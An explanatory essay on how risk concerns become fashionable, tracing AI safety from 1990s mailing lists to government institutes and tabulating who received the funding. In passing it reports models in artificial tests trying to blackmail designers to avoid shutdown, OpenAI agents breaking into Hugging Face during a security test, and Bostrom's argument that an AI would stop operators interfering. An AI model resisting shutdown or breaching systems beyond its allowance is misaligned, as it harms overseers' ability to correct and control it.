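# How mainstream institutions come to fund and credit concerns about technological risk

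## What does it mean for a risk concern to become fashionable?

A risk concern is a claim that a technology could do serious harm, combined with a demand for action. People have raised risk concerns about nuclear reactors, gene splicing, pesticides, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). An engineer's opinion that a machine looks dangerous becomes a risk concern when the engineer asks for a test, a rule, a research programme or a halt.

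Concerns about technological risk often start in a niche community, a small group mostly outside established institutions. Some later spread to mainstream institutions, meaning the universities, government bodies, large foundations, major companies and leading journals whose support confers standing. An early warner is someone who pressed the concern in public before mainstream institutions supported it. An entrant is a person or organisation that took it up after it had attracted money or standing. Neither term implies praise or criticism, since early warners can be wrong and an entrant may have come late because the evidence was not available earlier.

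Concern about extreme AI risks grew from a niche into a mainstream movement only in the 2020s, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Three overlapping groups recur in the history of that change. AI safety is research and policy work on preventing harm from AI, historically centred on severe risks from advanced systems. Its researchers study, for instance, how to keep a system's behaviour in line with human goals, and many of them worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. AI ethics is research and advocacy on bias, accountability, labour, power and other social harms of AI. It drew on older traditions such as engineering and computing ethics, and governments readily took it up. Official AI strategies very commonly include large sections on ethics. Effective altruism is a movement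 that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011, and the movement became an early source of money and staff for AI safety.

These groups overlap. Campos and Schiff list privacy, manipulation, misinformation and job losses among the worries that people in AI safety and AI ethics may share, and caution that broad descriptions of the two communities misrepresent many of their members.

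### Funding, credit and influence

When a concern gains support, the rewards take different forms and often go to different people. Funding is money, such as grants, salaries and donations. Credit is public recognition of who had an idea or gave a warning, through citations, prizes, appointments or histories. Influence is an effect on what people believe or do, whether or not anyone gets credit for it.

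An invented case shows how a concern can influence engineers years before institutions fund or credit it. Ruth Hale repairs lifts. In 2004 she starts a newsletter arguing that a hacker could stop internet-connected lifts between floors, and that manufacturers should keep the brakes off the network. A few hundred people read it, and the trade press mocks it. One reader, who designs brakes for a large manufacturer, quietly follows her advice. Twelve years later a hacker stops lifts in three cities, trapping office workers. The Marlow Foundation, where nobody has heard of Hale, gives Anders Holm, a professor of computer security, $5 million to open a centre for lift safety. Holm's first paper becomes the standard citation, and newspapers praise the foundation for its foresight.

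Hale had the earliest influence, since thousands of brakes work the way she wanted, but she got neither money nor credit. Holm got the money and most of the credit, although his centre may change little beyond what the brake designer had already changed. The foundation spent money and gained some credit, along with a good deal of influence over which questions about lifts people will study next. Who won therefore depends on whether one counts influence, money or credit. Nobody had to behave badly for this to happen, since Holm stole nothing and Marlow chose a competent researcher.

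### Support that feeds on support

A risk concern is fashionable when mainstream institutions support it partly because others already do. The more of these institutions that would have stayed out given the same evidence but no other supporters, the more fashionable the concern is. If all of them would have joined anyway, it is only widely held. This definition is close to ordinary usage. The sociologist Herbert Blumer, in a 1969 passage quoted in Oregon State University's *Collective Selection*, attributed fashion to a wish "to be abreast of what has good standing".

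Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, distinguish two motives for taking up a concern because other people support it. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk treat the apparent beliefs of others as evidence. In a reputational cascade, they go along to win approval or avoid censure, whatever they privately think. A foundation that funds a field because two careful foundations have already looked into it is learning from them. A dean who opens a centre because a rival university has one may be protecting a reputation. The two motives usually occur together and reinforce each other.

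The informational motive can be modelled exactly, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) sets out the simplest version. Decision-makers choose one after another whether to adopt or reject an initiative, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private clue that is right with probability p, somewhat above one half, and can see what earlier decision-makers chose but not their clues.

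The first decider follows its clue. If the second has a clue that agrees with the first choice, it makes the same choice; if its clue disagrees, the two clues cancel and it tosses a coin. Now suppose that both have adopted. The third knows that the first had a favourable clue and that the second probably did too, so it should adopt even if its own clue is unfavourable. Its choice then reveals nothing about its clue. The fourth faces exactly the problem the third faced and also adopts, as does everyone after it. (If the first two disagree, their choices cancel and the process starts afresh.)

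Under these rules, the probability that the crowd settles on the wrong choice is (1 − p)(2 − p) ÷ (2 − 2p + 2p²). If clues are right 70% of the time, that is about 25%, only slightly better than the 30% error rate of someone who relies on their own clue alone. If the deciders could see one another's clues, the crowd would almost surely end up right. In a cascade, the hundredth endorsement adds nothing to the evidence behind the first few. Bikhchandani and colleagues also show that a small amount of new information can break such agreement.

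Real institutions are less cut off from each other than the ones in the model. Foundations publish their reasoning, scientists publish data, and a cautious university can wait. The model shows that sensible, honest people can converge on an error, but not how often they do.

A fashionable concern may therefore be true or false. If ten more foundations fund lift safety because Marlow did, the concern has become fashionable, but it is still true that an intruder can stop a lift. A false alarm can also gain official support. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a strain of flu resembling the one that killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinating the whole American population. About 40 million people were vaccinated, the epidemic never came, and the programme itself led to some deaths. Hansen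 and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reports that one member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a clearer sign appeared, and that the minutes show no real discussion of the idea. The other members had scientific reasons for alarm, including theories about the timing of epidemics, so imitation can explain at most part of their agreement.

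Scholars of fashion in other fields have argued that it need not be frivolous. Abrahamson (1996), in *Management Fashion*, examined the rise and fall of quality circles, meetings in which workers discuss how to improve a product. By one estimate, 90% of Fortune 500 companies had adopted them in the early 1980s; a later survey found that more than 80% of the adopters had dropped them by 1987. Yet Abrahamson argues that managers follow fashions partly to learn, because they have real problems and hope that a new technique will solve them. He reserves the word "fashion" for beliefs that pass quickly, but a risk concern can stay fashionable for decades if institutions keep following each other. Barber, in *The functions and dysfunctions of "fashion" in science*, traced fashion in the social sciences to both intellectual causes (new ideas and methods) and material ones (new recruits, funds and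 professorships).

The causes are hard to tell apart in a current case. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. In an appeal for more funders, written when GPT-5 was OpenAI's newest model, it said that empirical evidence increasingly supported the theoretical arguments that had long convinced it. It pointed to artificial tests in which models had tried to blackmail their designers. A foundation that responded to the appeal might have been persuaded by the blackmail results, the example of a large and careful funder, or both.

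### The claim about who gains

A common complaint about these shifts is that once a concern is respectable, most of the gains go to latecomers who already had standing. Robin Hanson, in *Even When Contrarians Win, They Lose*, says he has seen this happen to people he knows. The complaint combines two things, when people arrived and how much standing they had. If Holm had written about lifts in 2004, he would have been an early warner with a university chair. If such a person later collects the grants, that fits the Matthew effect, the tendency for recognition and money to go to those who already have them, but it counts against the complaint because he wasn't a latecomer. A student who joins late and rises fast also counts against it if they had no reputation when they joined.

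The phrase "most of the gains" also needs care. The claim could be true of funding but not of influence, so each reward needs to be checked separately. Gains also have to be measured against what would have happened otherwise. Holm would probably have won money for another project if nobody had cared about lifts, so his $5 million overstates what he gained from the fashion. A tenth of that sum might have let Hale pursue the work as a career instead of a hobby.

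### Three kinds of evidence

Grant databases are the firmest evidence for large public grants, but donors choose what to publish. Coefficient Giving promises in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* to publish the "vast majority" of its grants, usually within a few months, with some entries combining several similar grants. An older version of the policy, Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, lists the exceptions: some grantees live under governments that have targeted people who run charitable projects, some ask for privacy, and some work on contentious political issues where publicity would help their opponents prepare. Political work is therefore more likely to be missing than a university fellowship, and gifts from individuals who publish nothing may be missing altogether.

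Databases can also overcount work on a newly funded concern when existing work is relabelled in its terms. Climate aid is a well-documented example, because donor governments mark their own projects as climate-related. In *Coming Out in the Greenwash* (2020), the Center for Global Development found that the share of bilateral aid marked as reducing emissions rose from 7.8% in 2010 to 13.2% in 2018, while the share going to plainly relevant activities such as wind and solar power did not rise. Almost none of Japan's aid to a Bangkok railway was marked as climate-related between 2010 and 2012, but all of it was between 2016 and 2018, although the project's stated purpose was still to ease traffic congestion. The relabelling made the growth in climate money from that one project look about twice as large as it was. A British schools programme in Pakistan also gained a climate mark partway through,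 although its project descriptions did not mention emissions.

The Center for Global Development allows that some of this may reflect real adjustments to old projects, but a larger study makes that explanation less plausible. In *Are international climate aid really climate-related?*, Bayramoglu, Neumann-Noel and Dequet (2023) used text analysis and hand-coding on 63,195 projects that donors had reported as climate-relevant and judged 48.6% of them to have nothing to do with climate. Where researchers relabel their work in the same way, a database will exaggerate how much new money a concern has brought to established institutions, because they have the most existing work to rename.

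Career histories are biased in a different direction because they over-represent the people who stayed. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists whose applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) narrowly missed funding with others whose applications narrowly succeeded. A narrow rejection led on average to a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system within ten years. Among the scientists who remained, however, 16.1% of the rejected group's papers over the first five years reached the most-cited 5% of their field, against 13.3% for the funded group. Anyone who interviewed only the remaining scientists would miss those who left, and would hear that rejection had been good for the people it affected.

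That might be right. When Wang and colleagues trimmed the winners' group to match the losses among the rejected, the gap narrowed but did not close, so the departure of weaker researchers does not seem to explain all of it. The study covers biomedical scientists who nearly succeeded, who are very different from people whose profession considered them cranks, but the warning still applies. Pressing an unpopular concern early in a career is risky, and a historian who starts from today's professors and directors will mostly find people for whom the risk worked out, which makes early warning look better rewarded than it was.

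Dissenters' own accounts tend to be biased in the opposite direction. They are often the only record of an unanswered letter or a job offer that never came, but they come from people with a stake in the matter. Hanson's list of eight contrarians who lost out, for example, ends with his own name. Someone who feels wronged may overrate how original their idea was, or leave out reasons for rejection that had nothing to do with the idea.

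The surviving accounts also come mostly from people who turned out to be right. People whose warnings were wrong seldom write memoirs about it, and few historians look for them. Hansen and Tickner did search for mistaken alarms about health and the environment, and collected 88 cases that critics had called needless. About a third turned out to be real risks, and another third remained unsettled. Only four met their definition of a false alarm, including the swine flu programme and a warning label on the sweetener saccharin. But the definition required that a government had acted and that scientists had later become highly confident that the suspected risk did not exist. It left out the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no regulator restricted the vaccine, even though vaccination in Britain fell. The count therefore shows that regulators' false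 alarms are rarer than their critics suppose, but not how often people who give warnings are wrong, because it excludes mistaken warnings that no institution took up. Without some idea of how many of those there were, nobody can tell whether an institution that ignored a correct early warning made an avoidable mistake.

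## How did concern about AI move from mailing lists to governments?

In the late 1990s a small group of futurists argued about superhuman machines on internet mailing lists. On one list Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the singularity, the idea that machines smarter than people will design still smarter ones until nobody can foresee what comes next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had just turned nineteen, joined in. He wanted the singularity to arrive soon. His *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000) proposed bringing it about through open-source AI development, with a target date of 2010. That July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

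When the Singularity Institute became a tax-exempt charity in 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that it was already studying "Friendly AI", meaning goal systems that would make a machine benevolent, and had begun to promote the idea to other AI projects. Its long-term purpose was still "to directly implement the Singularity" by building the first superhuman AI itself.

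Yudkowsky dates his change of mind to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes looking back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and seeing that it could have destroyed the world if it had worked. He resolved to stop until he knew how to build one safely. By his account, anyone who admitted to not being ready lost status at once among people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can match humans at most kinds of thinking. They respected programmers who had code, or at least a plan to write some once the funding came.

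The institute changed more slowly than its founder. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's official purpose until 2006 was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. In a later paper, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues said its aim was to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

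The first large academic centre for this concern, the Future of Humanity Institute, opened at Oxford in 2005 with money from the entrepreneur James Martin and closed in 2024. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of the institute's founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, retells a story in which Bostrom talked to Martin about existential risk and left him "blown away". Martin then made the largest gift Oxford had ever received, and a small part of it paid for the institute. (Campos and Schiff put the founding in 2003, but the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* confirms 2005.) The gift came because a donor found a philosopher persuasive, not because AI had advanced, and the new institute gave computer scientists no particular reason to pay attention.

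The same circle had links to people who wanted to build AGI, including Shane Legg, who commented under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay that Yudkowsky's plan was risky. Legg thought that solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so whoever did the safety work first would probably lose the race. He also thought that someone without a concrete design would miss important problems. Two years later, Legg and Demis Hassabis were among the founders of DeepMind, the first company whose stated mission was AGI. Campos and Schiff report that Yudkowsky had introduced the two men to Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. People worried about AGI had thus helped to finance an attempt to build it, at a time when most AI researchers did not take the prospect of AGI or the worries about it seriously.

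### How AI researchers received the warning

The AI profession examined the concern in 2008 and 2009 and rejected it. The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, convened a panel, whose interim findings appear in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). The panel reviewed earlier writing on an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves faster and faster. Its members expressed "overall skepticism" about such an explosion and about large-scale loss of control, as quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), and suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as too alarmist. The panel had considered the arguments,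 but it probably didn't help that outsiders were making them.

Some of the sceptics were themselves worried about catastrophes. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, relate that the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote *Our Final Century*, placed the singularity's best-known prophets at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. They consider the scepticism reasonable for its time, because the early claims had no formal framework or observations to support them.

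The Singularity Institute knew it had an image problem. It renamed itself MIRI on 30 January 2013. The immediate reason MIRI (2013) gave was that Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference, and two organisations with "Singularity" in their names would confuse people. The institute had also done market research, and MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) added that researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or partisan.

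In 2013, David Krueger started a master's degree at the University of Montreal, then one of the best places in the world for deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. In *Diary of a Doomer*, he recounts that he expected the experts to fall into one of three camps: they had good reasons not to worry about extinction, they looked forward to machines replacing humanity, or they had never really thought about it. He found that, with a few alarming exceptions, they had never thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would follow superhuman AI, Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

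Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) forced a discussion of the risks from AI. His best-known example is an AI with the trivial goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine need not see this one as silly. Whatever its goal, the machine will achieve more of it by staying switched on and controlling more resources. It therefore has a reason to stop its operators from interfering, and eventually to turn the whole planet, people included, into paperclip factories. Asking for only a million paperclips may not help, because the machine can never be quite sure it has counted correctly and could use endless equipment to check. Burden and colleagues question the assumption that the machine always picks whatever best serves a fixed goal, since humans are generally intelligent and don't behave like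 that.

Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and newspapers ran simplified versions of it. Krueger remembers that nearly all AI researchers were annoyed. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning and one of his supervisors, said that people "read too much science fiction" and went on Radio Canada to play down the worry. An email thread in their lab got 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. They also argued in person around that time, and Krueger remembers Bengio saying that whales have bigger brains than humans and are not superintelligent.

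Krueger writes that virtually everyone he raised the subject with mocked him or called him crazy. He is writing from memory, about opponents who later came to agree with him. He sounds more cheerful in the one document he reproduces from the time, his opening email in that thread, which tells colleagues that the study of advanced AI risks is "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". Yampolskiy provides other evidence of hostility in his collection of words that sceptics had used in print, including "crypto-religious", "luddite" and "paranoid". He is a partisan too, and calls some of his opponents deniers. His catalogue also contains serious objections, such as that the danger is too distant to work on or that other problems matter more. Andrew Ng, another leading deep learning researcher, made the objection about distance in 2015, when he compared the worry to fearing overpopulation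 on Mars.

### From Puerto Rico to "Concrete Problems"

The profession's attitude began to soften in 2015. That January the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit whose founders included the physicist Max Tegmark, brought AI researchers and people worried about AI together at a conference in Puerto Rico, with MIRI as co-organiser. An open letter and a list of research priorities came out at about the same time. In his email to the lab, Krueger complained that the list lacked urgency and guessed that it had been toned down to win wider support. If so, the approach worked, because researchers could sign a call for safe and useful AI without accepting Yudkowsky's beliefs.

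Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel, also reported that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, and he gave as the main reason that machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)". In 2012 a deep learning system called AlexNet had won the leading image recognition competition by a wide margin, and other successes followed.

At the end of 2015 Musk, the investor Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, then a non-profit, to build AGI and ensure that it benefited everyone. Companies could now hire people to work on the concern, and the new recruits framed it differently. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discussed accidents that a machine might cause without being superintelligent or hostile. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to avoid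 doing so. Researchers could test ideas about such problems on existing systems and publish the results in the usual academic venues. Campos and Schiff say OpenAI's practical research of this kind was one of the main things that brought AI safety into mainstream academia.

They also see power shifting in these years from MIRI towards people linked to effective altruism, who thought that the technical problems were solvable and that AI would improve gradually rather than in one sudden leap. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016. Krueger noticed that other researchers had stopped mocking him and treated his subject like any other speciality, though they did not share his alarm. When he told strangers at conferences that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, they would say that this was cool and describe their own work on computer vision.

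### ChatGPT, the letters and the summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks millions of people had talked to a capable AI system. The following March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. Musk signed it, as did Bengio, who eight years earlier had blamed science fiction for such fears. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio for work on deep learning, left Google and spoke publicly about the dangers. At the end of that month, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of professors and the heads of the top AI companies signed it. Krueger says he initiated the statement.

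The pause letter called on companies to make a sacrifice, and they did not make it. The statement made no specific demands, which probably helps explain why so many company heads signed it. Some signers did not mean what newspapers took them to mean. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, but explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI threatened human extinction. He thought it posed a risk comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously without panic, and had read the statement that way, so the headlines about extinction surprised him.

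Concern about AI reached heads of government within twelve months of ChatGPT's release, after taking some fourteen years to get a polite hearing from AI researchers. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records that Britain set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the UK AI Safety Institute, and that the United States issued an executive order on AI and created its own institute. In November 2023, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of AI.

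But these governments were trying to catch up with AI as a whole, and the risk of extinction was only one of their reasons. In 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. In February the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons. In June the US Department of Commerce renamed its counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes continued to test advanced models for dangerous abilities.

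### The turn to the public

MIRI (2024) wrote that research on controlling AI had gone far too slowly, and that it now considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend work on the most advanced systems. MIRI had originally set out to build superhuman AI, and then to make it safe. It would now put most of its effort into informing policymakers and the public.

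For about a decade, donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). By 2026, some of the movement's money was going to people who make online videos. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required its members to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. One member had previously made videos about novels. The British group ControlAI had drawn just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established YouTube creator drew 1.6 million.

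The campaign gained allies the older strategy had never sought. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon both endorsed a declaration calling for humans to stay in charge of AI and for AI companies to be accountable. Many of these allies do not share the movement's worst fears, and the videos often leave those fears out. The new approach also rewards exaggeration. One video-maker described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", which he justified by a detail deep in the company's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

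Extinction is not yet a leading public worry, despite the topic's popularity with viewers. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. The campaign has also drawn more organised opposition. Political committees with money from Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump call its members "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress. The Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. The most extreme form of the concern has much less support among experts than the general concern has among governments and donors.

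### Why did it happen when it did?

The dates suggest that good arguments were not enough on their own, though many early warners think they eventually won. Bostrom published the paperclip example in 2003, and by 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had explained why machines with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and gather resources. The 2009 panel reviewed the literature and was not persuaded. But the arguments did convince a few people who later became influential, and they gave everyone else a ready-made account of what might go wrong.

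Visible progress in AI fits the dates much better. AI researchers began to take the concerns more seriously after deep learning started to work, and governments acted after ChatGPT. Selman named progress as the main cause at the time, and he had co-chaired the sceptical panel, so he had no obvious reason to flatter the people it had dismissed. Progress also changed Krueger's mind. He had found the arguments "pretty good" but assumed that human-level AI was a century away. Then he watched Hinton's online lectures, cut his estimate to a couple of decades in one afternoon, and changed career.

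The same thing happened to others more recently. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluator METR described in August. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a first-person account of how the break-in made the danger feel real to someone who had read a list of Yudkowsky's arguments in 2022 and found it intellectually convincing, but had done little about it.

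Progress in AI cannot be the whole explanation, because Hinton and Bengio saw it as early as anyone and still dismissed the worry for years. It also does not explain why extinction, rather than unemployment or surveillance, became the subject of a summit, since people alarmed by a new technology still need someone to tell them which dangers to worry about.

Critics answer that donors paid for that. The Logic's *Doom Inc* (2023) described the 2023 letters as part of a coordinated and well-funded effort to convince policymakers and the public that AI threatens humanity. Campos and Schiff, who are friendlier to the movement, also partly attribute its rise to its close relationship with major donors. Donors had paid for many of the conferences, fellowships and policy staff that were in place when ministers suddenly wanted advice. Money therefore probably had a large influence on whose version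 of the concern governments heard first. But it does not explain the timing well, since Thiel and Martin were giving by 2006 and neither the AI profession nor any government followed. There is also little sign that money changed the mind of Hinton, who left a job at Google to say what he thought.

The remaining candidate explanation is endorsement by eminent scientists, which worked only when they came from the part of the field that had invented the new technology. Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, warned about AI in 2014 and got plenty of press, but Krueger's colleagues dismissed Russell as someone from the era before machine learning. Nobody could dismiss Hinton or Bengio on those grounds, and the Bletchley summit took place six months after Hinton left Google. ChatGPT had appeared only five months before he left, so the effects of the two events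 are hard to separate. Still, a minister who was already nervous about chatbots would have found it much easier to act once the technology's inventors shared that concern.

The campaigners understood the value of those names. In late May 2023, Tegmark emailed Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico who had signed the pause letter, to ask for his support again. The Logic reports that the subject line was "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Brena may have agreed with everything he was asked to sign, but the email led with who else was signing, and a government that counted signatures could not have told which experts had weighed the evidence for themselves.

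## Who has received the money for work on AI risk?

Early in 2011 the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that it spent about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and Anna Salamon, another full-time employee, $36,000. Visiting fellows got room and board, and a few also got $1,500 a month. Pay this low was unlikely to attract people who mainly wanted money. Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 the institute received over the previous year, or between a third and a half of its income. By 2015 it was spending $1.65 million, slightly more than it took in, according to Open Philanthropy.

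### Elon Musk's $10 million

In January 2015 Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. That July the institute chose 37 projects, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. The institute's call for proposals, in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, asked for work too speculative or too far from the mainstream to get money elsewhere. Projects suited to these grants would generally be poor candidates for funding from the US government's science and defence research agencies.

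The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists every recipient and amount, so readers can sort the grants by which recipients worked on AI risk first.

| Recipients in 2015 | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, run jointly with Cambridge | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| MIRI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Center for Applied Rationality | 4 | $530,737 | 8% |
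| People close to these groups who applied through other institutions | 6 | $522,012 | 8% |
| Other researchers, nearly all at universities | 26 | $4,152,081 | 62% |

The early organisations received between 30% and 38% of the money, depending on how one counts the third row, and most of that was a single grant to Bostrom. MIRI's two grants totalled $299,310. Stuart Russell at Berkeley received more than that on his own, but only three of the 32 ordinary project grants were larger than MIRI's main grant of $250,000.

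Russell is also hard to classify. He is in the bottom row because he was a professor, but he had publicly warned about AI the year before. Bart Selman, who received $24,950, is a clearer example of an entrant because he had co-chaired the 2009 panel that found the warnings too alarmist. Some of the university projects, such as one at Carnegie Mellon on faster ways to verify the software in machines, sound close to what their leaders would have studied anyway. These projects may be relabelled work, although their titles are weak evidence of that.

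A small grant could matter a lot to a small group. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) reported that $49,310 from this round and $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and a website. Her project was to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, a question few people were then paid to think about.

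Sources differ on the total even for this modest round. The annual report gives $7.1 million, the institute's current web page gives $6.5 million, and the listed grants add up to $6.7 million. Most of the grants began with a first instalment, so the institute's spending on all its work in 2015 came to only $2.9 million.

### Why OpenAI got sixty times as much as MIRI

Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in 2016 and published its reasoning. MIRI submitted five of its best recent results, which mostly concerned how an ideal reasoner should handle mathematical statements it has no time to check. Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Amodei, reviewed the work, as did seven outside professors and an outside graduate student. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on research that was unlikely to reduce AI risk much, and compared the output to what an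 intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time to discuss the work with its staff.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years. It made the grant partly because it thought its assessment of MIRI might be wrong, since so few people were qualified to make one, and partly to recognise that MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving machines the right values as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was paying attention. But it also counted some of that history against MIRI, because it believed MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem and wary of being associated with it. MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant to date.

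About six months later, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was little more than a year old. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that this was more than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, got a seat on OpenAI's board, and Open Philanthropy justified the grant mainly by that partnership. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, an organisation at the front of the field would have far more influence over events than one that only studied the risks.

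The sizes of the two grants are therefore a poor guide to what Open Philanthropy thought of each group's safety research. MIRI's grant depended largely on a review of its papers. OpenAI's came with a board seat, which gave Open Philanthropy a say in how a leading laboratory behaved, and MIRI had no comparable influence to offer.

Personal ties may have helped too. Amodei and Christiano, two of the four advisers who had reviewed MIRI's papers, worked at OpenAI by then and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this on the page announcing the grant. MIRI also had ties to Open Philanthropy, which had been talking to its staff for years and considered it part of effective altruism. Someone outside these circles would probably have found it much harder to start talks that led to a $30 million grant.

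People disagree about how much OpenAI gained from the grant. Some critics described by Campos and Schiff say it sped up the development of dangerous AI. Defenders reply that without it, OpenAI would have turned to other funders or raised its next money slightly earlier. If the defenders are right, the grant made little difference to OpenAI's finances and may have bought Open Philanthropy some influence for a modest sum.

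Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records another $2,652,500 over two years. With an earlier grant, these brought MIRI's general support to $6.9 million, less than a quarter of what OpenAI got. Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to the field as a whole by 2023.

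### The money in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, raised its technical AI safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains that better AI had made safety experiments easier, so the field now lacked money and people more than it lacked promising research directions.

The money pays for policy work, training and security as well as technical research. The best overview is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public. It covers funders including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors. Britain's main grant programme is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute set up to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend.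 Business Today reported in February 2026 that the fund had reached £27 million, including $7.5 million from OpenAI.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety | $157m | no separate figure | More than 200 grants in 2025 | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving, two wider funds | $409m | $1bn | Published grants in 2025; in 2026, planned spending on all catastrophic risks | Manifund |
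| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | An estimate; no list of its AI safety grants as of November | Manifund |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Other donors' money that Longview directs; the 2026 figure is a target | Manifund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Recommended grants, mostly for AI | Manifund |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | The 2026 figure is a ceiling and includes other causes | Manifund |
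| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Planned for the whole of 2026 | Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | AI safety research, mostly academic | Manifund |
| UK Alignment Project | no annual figure | over £27m | The whole fund, not one year's spending | Business Today |
| AI Forge (United States) | no figure | no total | Awards of about $1.5m over one year | Manifund |

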